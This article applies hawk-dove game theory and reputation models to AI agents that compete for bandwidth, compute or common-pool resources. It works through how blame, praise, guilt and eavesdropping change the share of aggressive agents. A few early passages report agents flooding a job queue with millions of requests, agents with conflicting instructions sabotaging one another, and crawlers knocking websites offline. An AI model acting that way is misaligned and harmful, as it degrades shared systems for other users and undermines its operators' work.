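# Reputation and blame among AI agents competing for shared resources

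## The contest over a shared resource

When several agents want the same limited resource, such as a patch of territory, a radio channel or time on a server, each must decide whether to take it by force, share it or give way. Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours like these spread through a population when the success of each depends on what everyone else does. Its standard model of this conflict is the hawk-dove game, which predicts a stable mix of aggressive and peaceful behaviour when fights do enough harm. Reputation and blame change how much agents gain from aggression, so they can change the mix. Biologists developed the theory for animals, and social scientists applied it to people. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs, often built on language models, that pursue a task for a user with little supervision.

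Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from the AI developer's red team, describes agents asked to manage job queues for a system with finite bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second, each trying to get its own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

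Anthropic puts failures of this kind down to similarity. Agents that share a model, a context and a set of tools tend to choose alike, so a bad decision by one is probably a bad decision by many. A forum where agents agree on a protocol might help, though that depends on how their users prompt them and on how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate. (The same report covers agents with conflicting instructions, which sabotaged one another's work.)

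In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite a similar problem outside the laboratory, where AI crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites accidentally knocked some of the sites offline. Small numbers of agents can cause trouble too. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models in four simulated everyday settings, including a shared compute budget and a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

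### Hawks and doves

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash their antlers together but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its side. Maynard Smith and Price argued that restraint benefits the individual, whereas the accepted explanation was that all-out fighting would harm the species. They simulated contests among five strategies, 2,000 for each pairing, with 60 points for winning and a loss of 100 for a serious injury. A strategy called Hawk, which attacks until it wins or gets hurt, averaged −19.5 against another Hawk. Mouse, which retreats at the first dangerous blow, averaged +19.5 against Hawk, so it could spread in a population of Hawks.

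Three years later, *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) introduced the two-strategy version now in general use. Let V be the value of the resource and C the cost of losing a fight over it (the paper uses D, but C is now usual). A hawk fights for the whole resource. A dove shares with another dove and yields to a hawk. The table gives the row agent's payoff, with the values for V = 4 and C = 10 in brackets.

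| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 (−3) | V (4) |
| **Dove** | 0 (0) | V/2 (2) |

The top left entry assumes the fighters are evenly matched, so each wins V half the time and loses C the other half. Two doves either split the resource or have an equal chance of getting all of it, so each gets V/2 on average.

For an AI agent, V might be a finished job, and C might be the computing time lost in a deadlock or the access lost when an operator bans the agent. The game requires only strategies and payoffs, so it applies whether or not the agents calculate consciously.

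### Why the mix settles at V/C

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small number of agents playing differently cannot displace it. Write E(S, T) for the payoff to an agent that plays S against an opponent that plays T. Maynard Smith and Price require that, for every alternative T, one of two conditions holds:

- E(S, S) > E(T, S): newcomers do worse against the residents than residents do against each other.
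- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T): newcomers match the residents in meetings with residents, but residents do better against newcomers than newcomers do among themselves.

When C exceeds V, neither hawk nor dove is evolutionarily stable. In the example, a lone hawk among doves earns 4, while the doves earn 2 with each other. A lone dove among hawks earns 0, which is still more than the −3 the hawks earn against each other.

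So consider a mix. Suppose a fraction p of a large population plays hawk (the hawk share) and agents meet at random. Then:

- hawk payoff = p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- dove payoff = (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives the hawk's advantage, (V − pC)/2, which falls steadily as hawks become more common. It reaches zero at p = V/C, the stable hawk share p*. For V = 4 and C = 10, p* is 0.4.

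| Hawk share p | Hawk payoff | Dove payoff | Population average | Hawk share then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | rises |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | stays |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | falls |

When the share of hawks is below 0.4, they earn more than doves and spread, but as they spread they meet each other more often and their earnings drop. Above 0.4 they earn less than doves and decline. Every strategy earns exactly 1.2 against the stable mix, so the first condition for stability gives only a tie, and stability depends on the second. Szabó and Fáth check the second condition in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Against any alternative that plays hawk with probability p, the stable mix earns (V − pC)²/(2C) more than the alternative earns against itself. This difference is positive unless p equals V/C, so no alternative can invade, and V/C is the only stable mix.

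The usual rule for how a population reaches an evolutionarily stable state is replicator dynamics, under which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With two strategies, as *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) explains, the hawk share p changes at the rate p(1 − p) times the hawk payoff minus the dove payoff, which here is p(1 − p)(V − pC)/2. Any population that starts with some of each ends up with a hawk share of V/C. The rule does not introduce missing strategies, so a population of only doves stays that way until an agent tries playing hawk.

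The stable mix leaves agents worse off than if all were doves. Agents divide the full value of the resource in every meeting and lose payoff only when two hawks fight. Such fights make up p² of all meetings and reduce the pair's combined payoff by C, so the average payoff per agent is V/2 − p²C/2. At p* = 0.4 that gives 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, compared with 2 if all were doves. No agent can do better by switching, because hawks and doves both earn 1.2. Making fights more damaging raises the average payoff at the stable mix. If C doubles to 20, the stable hawk share halves to 0.2 and the average rises to 1.6, because fights become a quarter as common while the damage from each only doubles.

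All of this holds only if C > V. If the resource is worth more than the cost of a fight, the hawk's advantage (V − pC)/2 stays positive even when everybody is a hawk, and doves die out. (Hawks also win at V = C, by the second condition.) With V = 4 and C = 2, each hawk in an all-hawk population earns 1, while each dove in an all-dove population would earn 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had been aggressive. The job queue looks closer to this case than to the one where C > V. A refused request presumably did the sender almost no harm, so an agent had little reason to poll less, however many others were polling.

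The V/C result also assumes that contestants cannot tell their roles apart. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that if both can see who reached the resource first, the V/C mix is no longer stable, even when arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. It is replaced by a convention in which either the first to arrive is prepared to fight and the second yields, or the reverse. Either convention settles every contest without a fight and brings the average payoff back up to V/2. A reputation is another visible difference between contestants, so it may also let them settle a contest without fighting.

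### What a population share means for AI agents

Animals pass strategies to their offspring. AI agents do not breed, so the hawk share needs translating.

The most direct way to interpret the contest is to count deployed copies. Willis and colleagues model 512 users, each running an assistant built on one of three language models with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" instruction. After a set of games, each user compares payoffs with a random peer and may copy that peer's model and instruction. Copying is more likely the further ahead the peer is, so combinations with higher payoffs spread, much as they would under replicator dynamics. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) examines the same kind of selection among strategies that language models wrote under aggressive, cooperative or neutral instructions. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies replicator dynamics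 itself to three types of language-model agent, starting from equal numbers.

The share of aggressive agents, p, can also change while the set of agents stays fixed. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned it reward. In this case, p is the fraction of agents whose learned policy is aggressive.

p can also be the probability that a single agent escalates. Maynard Smith and Parker pointed out that a stable mix in a population can come from fixed types or from identical individuals who each escalate with the right probability. In Johnson's (2026) *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, each agent computes its probability of trying to use a shared resource in every round, and a biased coin flip determines whether it tries.

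The choice between these readings hardly affects the arithmetic for animals, but it can for copies of one language model, because the arithmetic assumes that agents choose independently. If two agents each play hawk 40 percent of the time and choose independently, they clash in 16 percent of meetings and earn 1.2 each on average. If they are so alike that they always make the same choice, they clash in 40 percent of meetings, and the average payoff is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0. The hawk share is the same in both cases, but in the second, losses from fighting equal the entire value of the resource.

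*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports experiments comparing groups whose members received different numbers with groups whose members all received the same number. Both kinds of group chose each option at nearly the same overall rate, but the groups with different numbers completed more jobs. The agents had only correct information about their surroundings, and capacity still went to waste because too many of them chose one option. Similar agents can therefore leave part of a resource unused as well as overload it.

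### From two contestants to many users

The theory models a contest between two animals, but a server can have thousands of clients. How much of the theory still applies depends on who is harmed when too many agents are aggressive.

*Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2017) keeps the fight but extends the game to groups of N. If a group contains any hawks, the doves get nothing and the hawks fight among themselves, with more injuries the more hawks there are. Doves survive in the population only if the cost of fighting, C, exceeds V/(N − 1), where V is the value of the resource. For two contestants, this is the familiar condition C > V. For a group of five with V = 4, any cost above 1 is enough. Larger groups favour doves because a hawk in a large group meets more hawks.

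A common-pool resource is a stock that many can draw on and that overuse depletes, such as a fishery or a forest. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, ten users might share a stock of 40 units. In the first round, a restrained user takes 2 units and an intensive user takes 4. If all ten show restraint, 20 units remain and regrow to 40. If one of them takes 4, the stock recovers only to 37.8, and a restrained user's next harvest falls from 2 units to 1.89. If all ten take 4, nothing remains and the stock never recovers. This game has no fight in which an aggressor could be injured. An intensive user gains 2 extra units immediately, while everyone shares the damage to the stock.

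Aggression can spread much further when aggressors do not injure each other. In Willis and colleagues' imitation runs of the common-pool game with groups of 64, only 19 percent of users still gave the Collective instruction at the end, and total reward was 15 percent of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of four, the figures were 56 and 91 percent, probably because small groups sometimes consist, by luck, entirely of Collective agents, which do so well that others copy them. Larger groups therefore favor aggression in this game, where the harm is spread across many agents, but discourage it in the model where hawks injure each other.

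Unused bandwidth and server time do not grow back or accumulate, so the problem arises when demand exceeds the limit at a given moment. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this failure competitive resource overreach. Each agent requests what is rational from its own point of view, and the combined requests exceed capacity even though a workable allocation exists.

In Johnson's experiment of this type, seven agents running small language models (124 to 410 million parameters) repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, a group of diverse models that adapted to rewards overloaded the resource more often than a baseline in which each agent chose independently at random. Above that point, the adaptive group did better. The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, because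 Johnson set its access probability to capacity divided by the number of agents, a ratio that the system's builder must know beforehand and that the adaptive agents did not know.

The two-player game remains the starting point for the rest of the theory. Its payoffs are explicit, and the effect of changing one is easy to see.

### Blame, praise and two kinds of reputation

Other agents can make such a change. Blame, written b, is the payoff an agent loses for an aggressive act because of how others judge it. Praise, written a, is the payoff it gains for a peaceful act because of how others judge that. Both terms describe effects on the payoff table and don't imply that an agent feels anything. An agent loses b when others refuse to trade with it, put its requests last or report it to an operator, and it gains a when they do the opposite. In a common pool, blame can impose a loss on the aggressor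 alone that the resource itself does not impose.

Observers blame or praise an agent for its acts. A reputation is what they carry forward from those acts to later meetings, and the word covers two things that are easy to confuse.

A *fighting reputation* is what others believe about an agent's readiness to fight or its record of winning. The idea goes back to Maynard Smith and Price, whose simulation showed that the best reply to a Hawk was to retreat at once. They reasoned that animals would therefore gain from recognising and avoiding reckless fighters. But animals would then also gain from pretending to be reckless, and their rivals from challenging the bluffers. A signal that nobody can fake would avoid this problem. They suggested musth, a periodic frenzy in adult male elephants during which a dark fluid runs down the face. Other elephants keep away from a male in musth, and he may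 keep some of the rank he gains for a time afterwards. Animals can also learn from fights they watch, and *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) added such observers to the hawk-dove game.

*Moral standing* is a label, good or bad, that observers give an agent for how it treated others. To assign it, they need a social norm, which is a rule that turns an observed act into a label. Szabó and Fáth describe "standing" as a variable that can replace a long memory of past play, which is useful when agents meet a new partner each time. Indirect reciprocity means treating an agent according to how it has treated third parties.

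Both kinds of reputation require agents to recognise one another, and many AI systems give them no way to do so. In the study by Willis and colleagues, the assistants are anonymous by design, and each sees only how many others cooperated in the previous round. Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments of such assistants need supporting institutions, including reputation. Anthropic says that agents currently "enter the market with no reputation to lose" and that an operator can copy or repurpose an agent at will, which makes it unclear what a reputation would attach to.

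Where reputations do exist, the same act can move an agent's fighting reputation and its moral standing in opposite directions. Suppose observers watch an agent take the whole resource from a dove. The aggressor's fighting reputation rises. With V = 4 and C = 10, an observer who expects it to fight again does best to yield, for a payoff of 0 instead of −3, and the aggressor collects 4 without a struggle. Under most norms one would think of, its moral standing falls, and observers who act on that will make it lose b. The dove now looks like an easy target to observers who track fights, though those who track conduct will see it as a good partner.

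A reputation for fighting helps an agent even if no one approves of it, because yielding to a feared opponent is in the observer's own interest. Bad standing, by contrast, hurts an aggressor only if observers have a norm for assigning it and then treat the aggressor accordingly, even when they lose something by doing so.

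## How a given amount of blame or praise changes the share of aggressors

Suppose every hawk act costs the agent b in blame and every dove act earns it a in praise. Suppose too that blaming and praising cost nobody anything and that observers never miss or misjudge an act. The payoffs to the row agent become:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 − b | V − b |
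| **Dove** | a | V/2 + a |

A hawk loses b and a dove gains a whoever the opponent is, so the hawk's advantage falls from (V − pC)/2 to (V − pC)/2 − (a + b). It reaches zero at

p* = (V − 2(a + b))/C

With V = 4 and C = 10, the stable hawk share is 0.4 without blame or praise. Blame of 1, a quarter of the resource's value, halves the share to 0.2 and cuts fights from 16 percent of meetings to 4 percent. Blame of 2 removes hawks. Praise lowers the share by the same amount as equal blame, because the formula depends only on their sum, a + b.

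It takes blame of V/2 to remove hawks because a lone hawk among doves gets 4 where a dove would get 2, and blame has to cancel that advantage. The damage from losing a fight, C, doesn't affect this threshold, since a lone hawk never meets another hawk. While hawks remain, each unit of blame lowers their share by 2/C, so blame changes the mix less when fights are very damaging.

The formula also follows from the general rule for two-strategy games in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015). A stable mix exists only if each strategy earns more than the other when it is rare. Here, a + b must lie between (V − C)/2 and V/2. If C exceeds V, the lower limit is negative, so only the upper one matters. If V exceeds C, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a little blame has no effect. With V = 4 and C = 2, everyone still plays hawk at b = 1, half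 do at b = 1.5 and nobody does at b = 2. In cases like the job queue, where C is close to zero, the two limits nearly coincide, so a penalty slightly too small would change very little, while a slightly larger one would stop nearly all the excess polling.

Deterring hawks takes more blame in larger groups because a lone hawk has more to gain. If a group of N would otherwise split a resource of value V equally, a lone hawk gains an extra V − V/N by taking all of it. With V = 4, that gain is 3.2 in a group of five, compared with 2 in a pair.

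### Which aggressors observers blame

Observers may not object to every aggressive act. Some might blame only agents that take from a peaceful one, and others might react only when a fight breaks out. With b = 1, these rules lead to different mixes:

| Observers blame | Stable hawk share | With b = 1 | Blame that removes hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| every hawk | (V − 2b)/C | 0.20 | 2 |
| only hawks who take from doves | (V − 2b)/(C − 2b) | 0.25 | 2 |
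| only hawks who end up in a fight | V/(C + 2b) | 0.33 | no amount |

The stable share of hawks differs between the rules because hawks are blamed at different rates. If a hawk act receives blame B on average, the stable share is (V − 2B)/C. When observers blame every hawk, B is 1. When they blame only hawks who take from doves, a hawk escapes blame whenever it meets another hawk. At the stable mix, that is a quarter of its meetings, so B is 0.75 and the share is (4 − 1.5)/10 = 0.25. When they blame only fighters, a hawk is blamed in a third of its meetings, which gives a share of 0.33.

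As hawks get rarer, each one is blamed more often for taking from doves, because it meets almost nothing but doves. Blaming hawks only for taking from doves therefore removes them at the same b as blaming all hawks. Blame for fighting becomes less frequent as hawks get rarer, and the last hawk escapes it entirely because doves don't fight back. Even reducing the share of hawks to 0.2 with blame for fighting requires b = 5.

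Each fighter bears the cost of losing, C, half the time, so blame that takes an extra b from each fighter has the same effect as raising C by 2b. Chen and colleagues found that the stable share of doves also rises with the cost of fighting in larger groups, so this kind of blame should reduce aggression there too.

Collisions between agents in a shared system leave traces, such as deadlocks and error logs, but an agent that takes everything from one that gives way may leave none. An operator who relies on these traces might penalise only collisions, which is the least effective rule.

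### Blame compared with praise

Blame and praise of equal size produce the same share of hawks but different average payoffs. At a stable mix, hawks and doves earn the same, so the average payoff equals a dove's payoff, (1 − p)V/2 + a. This is 1.2 with neither blame nor praise, 1.6 with blame alone (b = 1), and 2.6 with praise alone (a = 1). With either blame or praise, the contests themselves yield an average of 1.8 per agent. Blame lowers this by 0.2 because a fifth of the agents lose 1 each, and praise raises it by 0.8 because four fifths gain 1 each.

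The figure of 2.6 holds only if praise leaves nobody worse off. Praise in the form of priority in a queue, for instance, makes other agents wait longer. The last column below assumes that providing each unit of blame or praise takes one unit from somebody.

| | Hawk share | Average payoff if free | Average payoff at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| a = 1 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| b = 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
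| a = 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Praise keeps its lead at a value of 1 but loses it at 2. Once blame has removed the hawks, no one is left to blame, so blaming uses up nothing more, whereas praise has to go to every agent at every meeting for as long as the peace lasts. If providing a unit of praise used up more than one unit, blame of 2 would be ahead.

*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) compares reward and punishment in a prisoner's dilemma where an institution pays for them. Among fifty simulated agents that imitated one another, reward and punishment of equal efficiency led to the same level of cooperation. But total payoff, after subtracting the institution's spending, was positive over a much wider range of conditions under reward. Under punishment, this total was positive only if each unit spent took more than two units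 from a defector. When each unit spent took three, the total peaked at around 80 percent cooperation, because harsher punishment cost more than the extra cooperation was worth.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, worked out exactly when reward does better than punishment in two similar games. If the two are equally efficient and shift payoffs by the same amount, reward does at least as well at every size of incentive, provided each unit spent delivers more than a minimum amount. For 100 agents, their formula gives a minimum of only about 0.09 units. Punishment can do better if it is much more efficient. In one example, where cooperation was worth 25 times its cost, each unit spent took 0.6 from a defector or gave 0.3 to a cooperator, and punishment did better at intermediate incentive sizes.

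These results support preferring praise, with some reservations. In both sets of games, a defector always earns more than a cooperator unless somebody intervenes, so there is no stable mix of the two like V/C. Nguyen and colleagues also count payoffs only while both strategies are present, which leaves out the fully peaceful state, where punishment uses the fewest resources.

### When observers admire aggression

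Judgement can also increase the share of hawks. If each hawk act earns h in admiration, the stable hawk share is (V + 2h)/C. With h = 1, the share rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the average payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.8 counting the admiration as a gain, or to 0.2 without it. At h = 3 doves disappear, because the admiration offsets a hawk's average loss from fighting another hawk. Contempt for doves (a negative a) changes the share in the same way but leaves everyone worse off than admiration does. Contempt of 1 also gives a hawk share of 0.6, but the average payoff is −0.2.

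Something like this happens in human honor cultures, where people gain standing by answering a wrong with force. *Herding, Warfare, and A Culture of Honor* used ethnographic records and folklore from around the world to link traditional herding to cultures that emphasise violence and revenge. In the simulations of *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, honor cultures survived where authorities were ineffective, even in very tough environments.

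Honor is an imperfect example of h, though, because it rewards retaliation more than aggression in general. If observers admire only hawks who fight another hawk, the stable share is V/(C − 2h), or 0.5 when h = 1. In the simulations, honor cultures and aggressive cultures also depended on each other much as predators and prey do. A constant h can't produce that pattern because it always leads to a steady mix.

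### Guilt

An agent may also lose something by acting aggressively even if no one else responds, as with guilt. If that loss is a fixed amount b, the formulas above apply unchanged. But economists usually model guilt as depending on what the other side expected.

De Marco, Romaniello and Roviello (2025), in *On Guilt Aversion in Symmetric 2×2 Anti-Coordination Games*, applied this idea to hawk-dove games between two players. A guilty player loses θ times the amount by which, in her view, her opponent's payoff falls short of what he expected. The parameter θ is her sensitivity to guilt. Suppose he expected her to play hawk with probability m, and she does play hawk. With V = 4 and C = 10:

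- If he played dove, he expected 2(1 − m) and gets 0, so her guilt costs her 2θ(1 − m).
- If he played hawk, he expected 4(1 − m) − 3m and gets −3, so her guilt costs her 7θ(1 − m).

Both amounts shrink to nothing as m approaches 1. A player whom everyone expects to be aggressive disappoints nobody and feels no guilt.

The equilibria change when θ passes a threshold. The threshold is what a hawk gains by taking from a dove instead of sharing, divided by what the dove loses. In the standard game both amounts are V/2, so the threshold is 1 whatever V and C are. Below the threshold, the mixed equilibrium still exists, but players choose hawk less often. For θ = 0.5, the paper's equations give a hawk probability of about 0.16, roughly what a fixed blame of 1.2 would produce. The probability falls to zero as θ approaches 1.

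Above the threshold, mutual dove play becomes an equilibrium, and the equilibrium in which both players mix vanishes. The two lopsided equilibria, in which one player takes everything and the other yields, persist however sensitive the players are, because the player who yields never expected anything else. Two new equilibria also appear, in which one player always plays dove and the other plays hawk with probability 1 − 1/θ. That probability is 0.5 for θ = 2 and rises towards 1 as θ grows, so more guilt doesn't guarantee less aggression. In a population where agents meet at random and cannot tell their roles apart, the lopsided equilibria are unavailable, and guilt above the threshold should leave only doves. If roles are visible, a convention in which one role takes everything and the other yields could persist despite guilt.

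If only one player feels guilt, the other becomes less aggressive. With θ = 0.5 for the first player and 0 for the second, the first still plays hawk 40 percent of the time, while the second drops to about 22 percent. At a mixed equilibrium, each player must play hawk just often enough to keep the other indifferent between hawk and dove. Guilt makes hawk less attractive to the first player, so the second must play it less often to keep the first indifferent. An evolving population is unlikely to settle at this equilibrium, though, because such a mix is unstable once contestants can tell their roles apart.

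Guilt about fighting can protect an aggressor. *Essays on Conflict Economics* (Critoph, 2019) models two herders who agree on how many goats each will graze on a shared pasture. Each then decides whether to keep to the agreement, and later whether to start a fight over the proceeds. A herder who starts a fight feels guilt, which is weaker if the other herder cheated and stronger if he cheated himself. With no guilt, both herders grazed too little because they expected to fight over the proceeds anyway. With a base guilt level of 40 they could keep to the agreement, and at 50 both overgrazed without fighting.

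If one herder overgrazes and the other does not, the cheated herder can seize proceeds worth 35.6. At a base cost of 40, the cheating lowers that herder's inner cost of seizing them to 34.3, so seizing is worthwhile and the threat deters cheating. At a base cost of 50, the inner cost is 42.9, and the cheated herder does not seize them. When the base costs were 60 and 20, the herder with the higher cost grazed little, the other grazed a lot, and the peace held. Guilt restrains aggressors only if it is stronger for taking than for fighting back.

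Designers can add guilt to an AI agent's reward. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) trained pairs of reinforcement-learning agents that took turns choosing between a safe payoff and a gamble on behalf of both. When a gamble went badly, the chooser lost reward in proportion to its partner's shortfall. Agents chose the safe option 10 percent of the time without this penalty, 15 percent with a penalty weight of 0.5, 40 percent with a weight of 1, and 46 percent with a weight of 1.118, which Mehta and Shah estimated from human data. Total return fell from 22.7 with no penalty to 18.4 with the largest. The task involves no fights, so restraint could not prevent losses from fighting. The evidence is also weak because each weight had only one training run and the human estimate was not statistically significant.

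### What a fixed b leaves out

All these formulas assume that agents reliably lose b for every aggressive act, so it is no surprise that aggression declines. They leave out the harder problem of explaining why anyone would impose the loss.

Guilt, which is blame an agent directs at itself, also has to survive selection. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which guilty agents lose some payoff after defecting. When any agent can meet any other, defectors without guilt exploit agents that feel guilty regardless of how their partners feel. Guilt does better if agents feel it only towards partners who feel it too, although checking for this also lowers their payoff. On networks where agents interact only with their neighbours, both kinds of guilty agent can survive by clustering together. A model with a fixed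 b leaves out the conditions that let guilt evolve.

The objection has less force when someone outside the contest sets the payoffs. An operator can cut an agent's quota for each aggressive request, and a developer can change what an agent learns to value. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned language-model agents with explicit moral rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The training could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. The designer of such agents chooses b, but still has to detect the aggressive acts. If only half of them are detected, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same average effect.

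When other agents do the blaming, the amount of blame probably depends on the share of hawks. Suppose only doves blame, and one randomly chosen agent witnesses each act. A hawk then loses b with probability 1 − p, and with V = 4, C = 10 and b = 1 the stable share is 0.25, the same as when observers blame only hawks who take from doves. This dependence matters more when fights do less damage. With C = 2 and b = 3, the hawk's advantage is 2p − 1, so hawks die out if they start below half the population and take over if they start above half, leaving no one to blame them. A fixed b of 3 would eliminate hawks whatever their starting share.

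*An evolutionary game with environmental feedback and players' opinions* (Lorits and Gubar, 2023) found a similar dependence on the starting point when opinions spread by imitation. Agents held one of two opinions about the state of the resource, and the more popular an opinion was, the more it shaped the payoffs. The hawk share settled at 0.33 if fewer than half the agents initially held one of the opinions, and at 0.7 otherwise. The model did not include opinions about other agents' conduct, but these could spread in the same way.

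A fuller account of reputation has to replace four assumptions behind the fixed b:

- **Aggression brings only the resource itself.** A fighting reputation can bring later gains too.
- **Observers condemn hawk acts and approve of dove acts.** Whether they do depends on their social norm, which may also excuse aggression against an aggressor.
- **Blaming is free.** If it costs the observer k, agents may leave it to others.
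- **Observers see every act and agree about it.** Under private assessment they can hold different opinions of the same agent, and some of those opinions will be wrong.

The relation p* = (V − 2B)/C still holds at any stable mix, as long as B includes all of reputation's effects on the difference between a hawk's payoff and a dove's. But B then depends on the hawk share and on how observers behave, so a modeler has to derive it.

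## Why a reputation for winning fights can increase aggression

Opponents may give way to an agent known for winning fights. This adds to the reward for aggression, so a fighting reputation can counteract blame. According to Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*, many researchers had instead expected fights to become rarer, because they thought animals watched fights to avoid dangerous opponents.

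Johnstone checked this by adding a third strategy, the eavesdropper, to the hawk-dove game. An eavesdropper plays dove against an opponent that won its last contest and hawk against one that lost. Hawks and doves ignore their opponents' records. The eavesdropper's rule requires a winner in every contest, so when two doves meet, one of them gets the whole resource at random (their average payoff is still V/2). Two hawks each have an even chance of winning, as before.

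### Why it pays to watch

Let V = 1 and C = 2. Without eavesdroppers, half the population plays hawk and everyone earns 0.25 on average. A hawk beats every dove and half the hawks it meets, so it wins three quarters of its contests, while a dove wins a quarter. An agent's last result is therefore fairly good evidence of its strategy.

Now add a single eavesdropper, which is as likely to meet a hawk as a dove:

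- Against a hawk, it yields three times out of four and fights once, for an average of −0.125.
- Against a dove, it takes everything three times out of four and has an even chance of the resource otherwise, for an average of 0.875.

Overall it earns 0.375, 50% more than the other agents. An agent that chose hawk or dove by tossing a coin would earn 0.25, so the whole gain comes from watching.

The gain shrinks as eavesdroppers spread. An eavesdropper responds to its opponent's last result, not its own, so its record doesn't help another eavesdropper predict its behaviour. If both lost their last contests, each attacks the other. Eavesdroppers can't take over the population, because they would then earn only 0.25 each, while a lone hawk that had won once would never be challenged again and would collect the full value of 1 every time.

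### Why every victory is worth more

All three strategies persist in a stable mix. Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, give the shares:

- eavesdroppers: x = 8V(C − V)/(C² + 8CV)
- hawks: a fraction y = V(C + 8V)/(C² + 8V²) of the rest

For V = 1 and C = 2, the share of eavesdroppers, x, is 8/20, or 40 percent. Hawks make up 10/12 of the remaining 60 percent, which is 50 percent of the population, and doves are the last 10 percent. Hawks also made up 50 percent before eavesdroppers were added. Their share stays the same because (1 − x)y always simplifies to V/C. Eavesdroppers displace only doves, so counting only the committed hawks would not reveal the change.

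But winning now also raises a hawk's payoff in later contests. A hawk that won its last contest earns 0.25 on average in the next one, and a hawk that lost earns −0.35. The difference of 0.6 comes entirely from eavesdroppers, who yield to the winner (a payoff of 1 for the hawk) and fight the loser (−0.5). A hawk that has just won is also more likely to win again, with a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.55, and this second win has the same benefits as the first. Adding up these benefits over all later contests gives 0.6/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75, so a hawk is in effect competing for 1.75 when the resource is worth 1.

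The same calculation gives an eavesdropper an extra 0.56 for each win and a dove an extra 0.25. So everyone gains from a record of winning, but doves seldom have one because they now win only one contest in sixteen. Johnstone wrote that a winner's reputation "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource".

### How much more fighting there is

Half of all agents won their last contest, so an eavesdropper plays hawk half the time. Hawk therefore makes up 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 70 percent of choices, up from 50 percent.

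To count the fights, we need to know how often each type won its last contest. A hawk wins with probability 0.75 after a win and 0.55 after a loss, which works out at 0.6875 in the long run. For an eavesdropper the figure is 0.375. There are then three kinds of fight:

- **Two hawks** meet in 0.5² = 25 percent of meetings and always fight.
- **A hawk and an eavesdropper** meet in 40 percent of meetings. The eavesdropper fights only if the hawk lost last time, which has a probability of 0.3125, so these fights make up 12.5 percent of all meetings.
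- **Two eavesdroppers** meet in 16 percent of meetings. Each attacks if the other lost last time, so both attack with probability 0.625², which adds 6.25 percent.

In total, 43.75 percent of meetings end in a fight. Each fight lowers the pair's combined payoff by C, so the average payoff per agent is V/2 − 0.4375 × C/2 = 0.0625, a quarter of the average without eavesdroppers. The table also shows the result for V = 4 and C = 10.

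| | V = 1, C = 2: no eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers | V = 4, C = 10: no eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Eavesdroppers | none | 40% | none | 46% |
| Doves | 50% | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| Hawk acts | 50% | 70% | 40% | 63% |
| Meetings that end in a fight | 25% | 44% | 16% | 33% |
| Average payoff | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1.2 | 0.37 |

Fights are still rarer than the level of aggression would suggest. If agents chose hawk 70 percent of the time regardless of their opponent, 0.7² = 49 percent of meetings would end in a fight. Watching reduces fights between eavesdroppers and hawks from 20 to 12.5 percent of meetings, while fights among eavesdroppers rise from 4 to 6.25 percent. Eavesdroppers do avoid dangerous opponents, as some researchers expected, but this prevents too few fights to make up for the extra aggression.

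The formula (V + 2h)/C would also give 70 percent if each hawk act brought admiration of 0.2, but Johnstone's model does not include admiration.

Eavesdroppers are most common when C is four times V, where they make up half the population. At that ratio, the share of hawk acts doubles from 25 to 50 percent. When fights are even more damaging, eavesdroppers become less common because there are fewer hawks to avoid.

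### Similar opponents and mistaken observers

So far we have assumed that agents meet at random. Baker and colleagues studied what happens when similar agents meet more often than they would by chance, as animals do if relatives live close together. AI agents might too, if an operator runs many copies of one agent on the same server. In the researchers' model, an agent meets its own type with probability r + (1 − r)f, where r is relatedness and f is that type's share of the population.

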